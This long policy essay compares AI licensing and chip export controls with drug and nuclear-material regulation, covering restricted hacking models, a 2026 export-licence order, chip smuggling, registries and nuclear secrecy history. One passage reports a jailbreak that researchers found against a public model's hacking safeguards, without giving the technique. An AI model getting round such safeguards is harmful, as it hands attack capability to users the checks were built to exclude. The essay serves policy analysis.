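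In 2026 AI developers began to restrict their best hacking models to selected users. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and offered it through a programme, Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme started with 12 American technology and financial companies and soon added about 40 software companies. All of them were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals had similar models. *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (Bhutia) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic's announcement and also limited it to a small group.

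A developer that hosts its model has much more control than a drug wholesaler, which can no longer track a tablet once the pharmacy sells it. The developer can inspect each request and cut off a user immediately. Anthropic keeps customers' data from one of its models for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

But the developer also has the wholesaler's conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. Foreign governments and companies also wanted Mythos, and Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 more organizations, which officials approved. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 others. According to the Washington Post, these included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the developer quickly cut off a global telecommunications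 company when the government asked. Some reports identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

Even with careful vetting, a leak becomes more likely as more organizations get access. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others. With 12 organizations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%. With 161, it is 80%. That risk may be tolerable for a hosted model, since the developer can close the account. If the 161 organizations held the weights, a single leak could be permanent.

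### The export licence order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was open to the public but had more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call he had scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

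On June 12 officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm, requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. By 10 pm the company had taken both offline for everyone, including Americans.

It did so because of a rule about "deemed exports". Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign users in California as well as those in France, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable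 5, Claude Mythos 5*, adds that many requests reach a model through other companies' software. Anthropic would have had to identify the people using that software as well.

A drug wholesaler can obey an order to supply only registered pharmacies because the register already exists. There was no such register of Fable's users, and nobody could have built one in an evening.

#### What each side says

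Administration officials say Anthropic knew about a serious risk and would not deal with it. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* recounts. Trust was already low, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over the foreign telecommunications company.

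Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable, and a source close to the company denies that it refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complains that officials gave it only verbal evidence, and describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect the government to believe it.

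The two sides also disagree about what the jailbreak did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. When Anthropic later tried the examples from Amazon's report with other models, it found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It also says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extremely strong before and after the changes.

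Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published a technical case against them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said other agencies had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). It is harder to judge whether Anthropic took the warning seriously enough, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous people on one side or the other.

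#### How it ended

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

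By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. So the order produced a stronger safeguard, though Anthropic maintains that the behavior it blocks was routine defensive work.

The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. A Fable customer with employees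 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence based on distillation. If a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, access to Fable might amount to receiving part of the technology. The essay finds this argument unconvincing, because the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

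The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result worse than a formal licensing system, partly because companies have no proper way to appeal. The DEA's rules offer a better precedent. A registrant normally gets a hearing before losing its registration, and can then go to court. This process took about four years in Masters' case, which is far too long to wait when an AI model is dangerous. But the DEA can suspend a registration immediately if the danger is imminent, and hold the hearing afterwards. A law for AI could copy this, with a short deadline for officials to give their reasons.

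### Copies that need no supplier

Licensing works best when the holder has to keep coming back to the supplier.

| What the holder has | Needs further supply? | Effect of withdrawing the licence |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy's stock of oxycodone | Yes, usually within weeks | The pharmacy runs out, but patients keep what they have |
| A soil gauge with cesium-137 | Not for many years | Officials still have to recover the gauge |
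| Access to a hosted AI model | Yes, for every request | The developer can end access at once |
| A downloaded copy of an AI model | No | The copy still works |

Radioactive cesium takes 30 years to lose half its strength, so a thief would not need a new supply for a long time. Model weights do not decay, and their holder can give away copies and keep the original. A law could still punish people for holding an unlicensed copy, but the authorities would have to find each private holder without order records.

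The Anthropic case shows the limits of licensing one supplier. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its main models. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get elsewhere. The order might have been more useful for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at hacking than any other model, but even then it would have helped only until an open model caught up.

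American export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable. The exemption seems to fit open-weight models much better, so the law is weakest for the models on which licensing is already hardest to enforce.

Many people run downloaded models on rented computers, so governments could require cloud providers to check their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

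In November 2026 the department issued a narrower rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as closing a way around chip export controls. A licence requirement now applies to advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center therefore has to know who owns its customers, which is easier to establish than every user's nationality.

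Such checks could make it harder to train a powerful model or run thousands of copies. They would do much less to stop someone from running a single copy on their own hardware, or from renting a little computing power from each of several providers. Pharmacies split their orders in the same way, but the DEA had a database in which it could have added them up. Cloud providers have no such shared record, and whoever ran one would see many companies' confidential work in detail.

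## Controlling a scarce ingredient

A licensing system works better when everyone depends on an ingredient that few people can supply. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments have tracked both for more than half a century. Many people who want to regulate AI hope to do something similar with the specialized chips that developers use to train and run models.

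### What makes a bomb hard to build

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the type of atom that a uranium bomb needs. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. To enrich uranium that far, a country usually needs thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate atoms that differ in weight by about 1%.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors produce it inside their fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel to extract it. Like enriching uranium, this requires industrial plants that are expensive to build and hard to hide.

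Both materials give off radiation that inspectors can detect, and swabs from a building can reveal traces long after someone handled them there. Someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs the material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that design information alone has often not been enough for a country to get a weapon.

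### Accounting for plutonium

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should worry its inspectors. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains this as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also sets how quickly a loss should be detected, based on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts.

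| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Inspectors aim to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

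The advisers who proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines rather than requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis, according to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Some critics consider the 8 kg figure for plutonium too high because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

At a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, nobody can simply count items. The operator measures what comes in and what goes out, takes stock at the start and end of a period, and calculates

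material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. Then 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is unaccounted for. But each of these figures is a measurement, so the gap may just be measurement error.

Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA expects a plant of this type to balance its plutonium account with a standard error of about 1%. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a 40 kg discrepancy in the account would be within the expected error.

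A loss has to be much larger than the standard error of 80 kg before inspectors can be confident of detecting it. To limit false alarms to 5% of years, they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. Because measurement error can also hide part of a real loss, the true loss must be another 1.65 standard errors larger, or 264 kg in all, to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. This is enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to measure its yearly flow to within about 0.03%.

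Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, made essentially this argument in a 1990 paper. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls that paper seminal and urges the IAEA to improve basic accounting at declared plants before relying too heavily on newer methods.

More frequent stocktaking makes sudden losses easier to detect. If the plant balances its account every month, a 1% error is only 6.7 kg of plutonium, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. Slow theft is harder to catch because the monthly errors accumulate. If they were independent, they would partly cancel and add up to about 23 kg over a year. But an instrument that reads 1% too high in January will probably do the same in February. If that error persists all year, it still totals 80 kg.

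Inspectors also watch the plant itself. They check its pipes against the drawings during construction, seal containers, and install cameras and radiation detectors that run when nobody is there. A thief would have to get the plutonium past all of these and also hide the loss in the accounts. In a training interview from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a safeguards specialist explains that inspectors check only a sample of the operator's measurements, which works only if the operator measures accurately.

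Even an honest operator can have a large gap in its plutonium accounts. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kg short after 25 years, about 3% of the plutonium it had separated. Officials later explained most of the shortfall by radioactive decay and plutonium that had gone into the waste, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

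### Controls on suppliers

Countries that export nuclear equipment also try to keep it from buyers who might use it for weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members keep common lists of sensitive goods and attach conditions to their sale, such as IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country.

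These controls have made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but determined buyers have found ways around them. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network bought ordinary-looking components from companies in many countries, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya.

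### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chain for AI chips with the one for uranium, and several later proposals draw on this comparison. Uranium ore must be mined and enriched before it becomes reactor fuel or bomb material, and factories must turn raw materials into AI chips before developers can use them to train models. Both chains include a stage that is difficult, expensive and open to monitoring. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large amounts are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply it, regulators can measure it, and few companies make the hardware.

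*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, makes the strongest recommendation, that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends continuing to strengthen export controls on chips, partly so that an international AI agency could later use them as leverage.

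| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few companies |
| How inspectors could find it | Radiation and chemical traces | Size and power use of data centers |
| How to account for it | Weighing and sampling, with measurement error | Counting serial numbers |
| How long it stays useful | Decades or longer | A few years at the leading edge |
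| What it produces | One bomb per batch | Models that anyone with the weights can copy |
| Amount needed for a given result | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls every year |

The best argument for controlling chips is that so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. By comparison, each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues.

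Chips are also much easier to count than plutonium. A data center either has a particular chip or it does not, so honest records should match its stock exactly. Because chips soon become outdated, a buyer who wants to stay at the leading edge has to keep buying them, whereas stolen plutonium would still work in a bomb decades later.

Unlike uranium, a chip gives off no radiation, and a port inspector cannot easily tell a crate of AI servers from a crate of ordinary ones. Sastry and colleagues admit that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model. Publishing its weights lets everyone else skip the training, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to that.

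The purpose of a chip is also harder to judge. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs, but argue that the important similarities end there. A country can run nuclear power stations without weapons-grade uranium or separated plutonium, while the same AI model may help one user design a medicine and another a nerve agent. Röhrlich points out that the line between civilian and military nuclear technology was never so clear. France reprocesses spent fuel for its civilian reactors, and a centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Still, uranium enriched to 90% is an obvious warning sign in a way that a hall full of AI chips is not. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) adds that the AI models that armed forces already use tend to need relatively little computing power, so counting chips could miss many of them.

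### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, and in April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export that too.

The United States later relaxed its controls. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications case by case. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The arrangement imposed a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

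The Chinese government then restricted the imports itself, because it wants to depend less on American technology. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the government had not yet allowed them into the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

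That weakens the comparison between chips and uranium, because supplier controls give no leverage over a buyer who is prepared to do without the supplies. AI Frontiers had argued in 2025 that export controls encourage the target country to develop substitutes, and that the market dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia is temporary. On this view, controls give the United States a temporary advantage that it must decide how to use. Beijing's restrictions fit the argument, but Chinese companies still want more computing power than they can get, so the substitutes evidently do not meet demand yet.

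The United States tightened its rules again on November 19. Besides requiring licences for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, the rules now require them for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, Morrison Foerster reports. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips would be diverted from these countries. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them.

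The rule on remote access applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Companies cannot avoid it by splitting the chips among data centers that work as one system.

The same rule formally abolished most of President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and put certain model weights under export control. The department has removed the category for weights but kept controls on the hardware.

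### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The research group combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, had gone missing on their way through other countries. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The group lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

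The allowance for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. If 150,000 of the reported chips reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 if investigators had detected 80% of all smuggling, but 1.5 million if they had detected only 10%. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible, and chose a middle value of about 25% partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud.

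Two other estimates are similar, given their wide ranges, but they add less support than they seem to because the estimates are not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for its second estimate.

Customs records provide a more independent check. When one nuclear plant ships material to another, inspectors compare what the sender and receiver recorded. Juniewicz made a similar comparison for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is large, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries often classify the same goods differently.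 In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) also found shipments through Southeast Asia among the likely routes, along with purchases by Chinese universities.

When nobody keeps proper accounts, many AI chips can go untracked, as happened at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents them out. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so, about 37%, were unaccounted for, and measurement error cannot explain the gap because chips are counted as whole units.

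Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no number. Two of the eight data center operators it said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nuclear inspectors sometimes check several sites on the same day so that an operator cannot move material between them and have it counted twice. They also do not work for the supplier, whereas Nvidia was auditing one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia.

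Other cases suggest that simple checks before a sale would have helped. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country that has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal before the November rule. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. The controls have still made chips scarcer and more expensive in China. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

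### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and each time it is sold or moved. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry, with identifiers that are hard to tamper with. Regulators could then account for advanced chips worldwide, as Nvidia tried to do for Megaspeed's.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists ways a country could cheat. It could under-report a chip factory's production, install undeclared machines there, or build a secret factory. It could also divert chips from a data center or during transport, or claim to have melted down chips that it kept. Inspectors at chip factories could deal with much of this, and there are few factories to inspect.

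*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. The equivalent of a nuclear plant's stock list would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data center. Krawec considers this sound in principle but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand the reports. National governments face less of an obstacle, and the United States could require such reports as a condition of an export licence.

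A registry shows where chips are supposed to be, and location checks could show whether they are there. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes growing interest in these among American policymakers. In one version, a trusted computer sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so

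greatest possible distance = 300 km × milliseconds ÷ 2

We divide by two because the signal travels both ways. If a computer in Singapore gets the chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer shows much less about where the chip is, because ordinary network delays could have caused it.

Such a check would not reveal what a chip is doing, and a smuggler could keep it offline or try to extract the key. But if a chip stopped responding, investigators would have a reason to visit. Hundreds of thousands of chips are already in the wrong place, so the checks would mainly help with future sales. They would still be useful, because older chips lose much of their value within a few years.

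### How quickly a fixed limit is overtaken

A regulator who can account for 8 kg of plutonium today will be guarding against roughly the same danger in ten years, but the number of chips that a dangerous AI project needs keeps falling.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average. The cost of scoring 75% on one test of PhD-level science fell far faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and $455 in three.

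These figures are for running models. Training costs have fallen more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability by a factor of about six each year.

If something costs R times a fixed limit today, and its cost falls by a factor f each year, it drops below the limit after

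log R ÷ log f years

| Cost today | Falls below the limit at 13-fold a year | Falls below the limit at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 11 months | 15 months |
| 100 times the limit | 22 months | 31 months |
| 1,000 times the limit | 32 months | 46 months |

The 760 H100s in the November rule would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their top speed, so nobody would use them for a training run of that size. But if training methods become six times as efficient each year, the methods available two years from now would let the same chips train an equally capable model in about three and a half months.

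Thresholds based on training compute already miss some of the strongest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California used the same figure in a 2025 law. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would not have known which models were below the threshold.

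Lawmakers would do better to use compute as a first filter and then test what the models can do than to keep lowering the threshold. To keep up with a sixfold yearly improvement, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall within four years below 10^23, the EU's starting point for general-purpose models. A limit that low would cover a great many harmless models.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. That also conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which called compute the dominant factor in AI performance and compared it to the amount of fissile material in a bomb. Anthropic has better data on its own models than outsiders do, but it is only one company.

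Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that cheaper training also helps the leading developers, who use the savings to build better systems. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as the final training run. The industry's purchases are consistent with that view. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added worldwide was doubling every nine months.

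Large-scale use also takes many chips. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, someone with 80 can run ten copies, while a company with 800,000 can run 100,000. This difference matters to a government that wants to automate its research or search every important program for security flaws. Sastry and colleagues therefore see chip controls as a way to influence when people gain a capability, and want society to use the delay to prepare defences.

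How much the delay helps depends on the danger. In a contest between states, a country that is always two years behind remains at a disadvantage, so chip controls can keep working as long as the supply stays concentrated. But a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon only needs a model that is good enough, and once such a model runs on a handful of chips, controlling the millions of others will not stop that attack.

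## Keeping designs and model weights secret

Governments have tried to keep nuclear weapon designs secret, as AI developers do with the weights of their hosted models. Secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, largely because a country that obtained a design still had years of work ahead of it, but someone who obtains a model's weights can start using them almost at once.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

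The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told few people, because he saw that it might lead to weapons. The idea became much more obvious after German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that three other physicists then thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. Szilard persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, not to publish, but a French team published in the spring of 1939. Germany began a secret project that April.

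American scientists later stopped publishing their most important results, but in 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals, and guessed why.

Spies supplied far more, delivering 10,000 typed pages in total by one Soviet estimate. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research, at about the time American scientists first saw it. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, gave the Soviets a detailed description of it. Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better.

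According to Ord, people often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building the bomb. It tested its first bomb in 1949, so without spies it might have needed until 1950 or 1951.

The United States revealed one of the biggest secrets itself when it bombed Hiroshima, because until then no government could be sure that an atomic bomb was possible at a cost it could afford. The Soviet government expanded its own programme immediately afterwards. Days after the bombing, the Americans published an official history of the project, partly to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. Officials removed a sentence from the second version that they had meant to leave out of the first. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the subject was important.

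Ord concludes that an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. Rivals would be close behind, so developers could not postpone safety research until they were about to build a very powerful system. One objection is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, with a network that drew on widespread sympathy for communism. Ord thinks a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in the same way, which is plausible, but Ord is extrapolating from one very unusual case.

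Other researchers doubt that secrecy is desirable at all. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's decisions and the trust rivals need to cooperate.

### Secret from birth

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces the nuclear rule to the Manhattan Project, which treated everything it learned about atomic energy as "born classified".

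In 1979 the government used the doctrine against *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had worked from public sources. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that this made no difference under the government's theory, because the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. A federal judge blocked publication on March 9, and according to *The H-Bomb Case* the ban lasted six months and 19 days.

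The government dropped the case because a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

The lawsuit probably helped Morland's article more than the magazine could have. According to the sociologist MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the suit drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of Morland's guesses. It also made collecting information on hydrogen bombs a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

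The government's argument had some merit, because facts that are harmless when scattered across a library may save a foreign weapons programme time once somebody puts them together. But an injunction binds only people within the court's jurisdiction, so an American court could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights.

### The designs that Khan sold

A. Q. Khan's network sold weapon designs as well as centrifuge technology. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 and handed over bomb drawings, some with Chinese text, that had arrived in bags from an Islamabad tailor's shop. Much of the centrifuge equipment Libya had bought was still in crates. Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later, and the government pardoned him.

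Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete system for making weapons that Khan promised. Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to run it.

Investigators also found weapon designs on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates. The Swiss government destroyed its copies to keep them from terrorists, but because computer files are so easy to copy, nobody could show that no others existed.

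### Skills that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a design is not enough to build a bomb, because the work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare this skill to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If designers retired without training successors, the skill would disappear with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

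Their evidence begins with Los Alamos. In 1942 the physicists already understood the basic science, and some thought designing the bomb would be easy once they had the material. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the growth came from engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

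The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former employees of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs only approximated an explosion and that they still needed judgment to know when to trust the results. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapon design and given up. New recruits took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from only about 50 to 70.

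Finally, MacKenzie compares the countries that built bombs:

| Country | Serious work began | First test | Years taken | Designers had worked on an earlier bomb? | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

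A country needs more than a design to build a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb, but neither was much faster than the Americans. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments despite having Fuchs's description. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it needed over 1,000 staff on the weapon alone and ended up with a different design. American officials say that China later gave Pakistan the plans of a tested bomb, and that the Pakistanis took several more years to master part of it.

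#### How strong the evidence is

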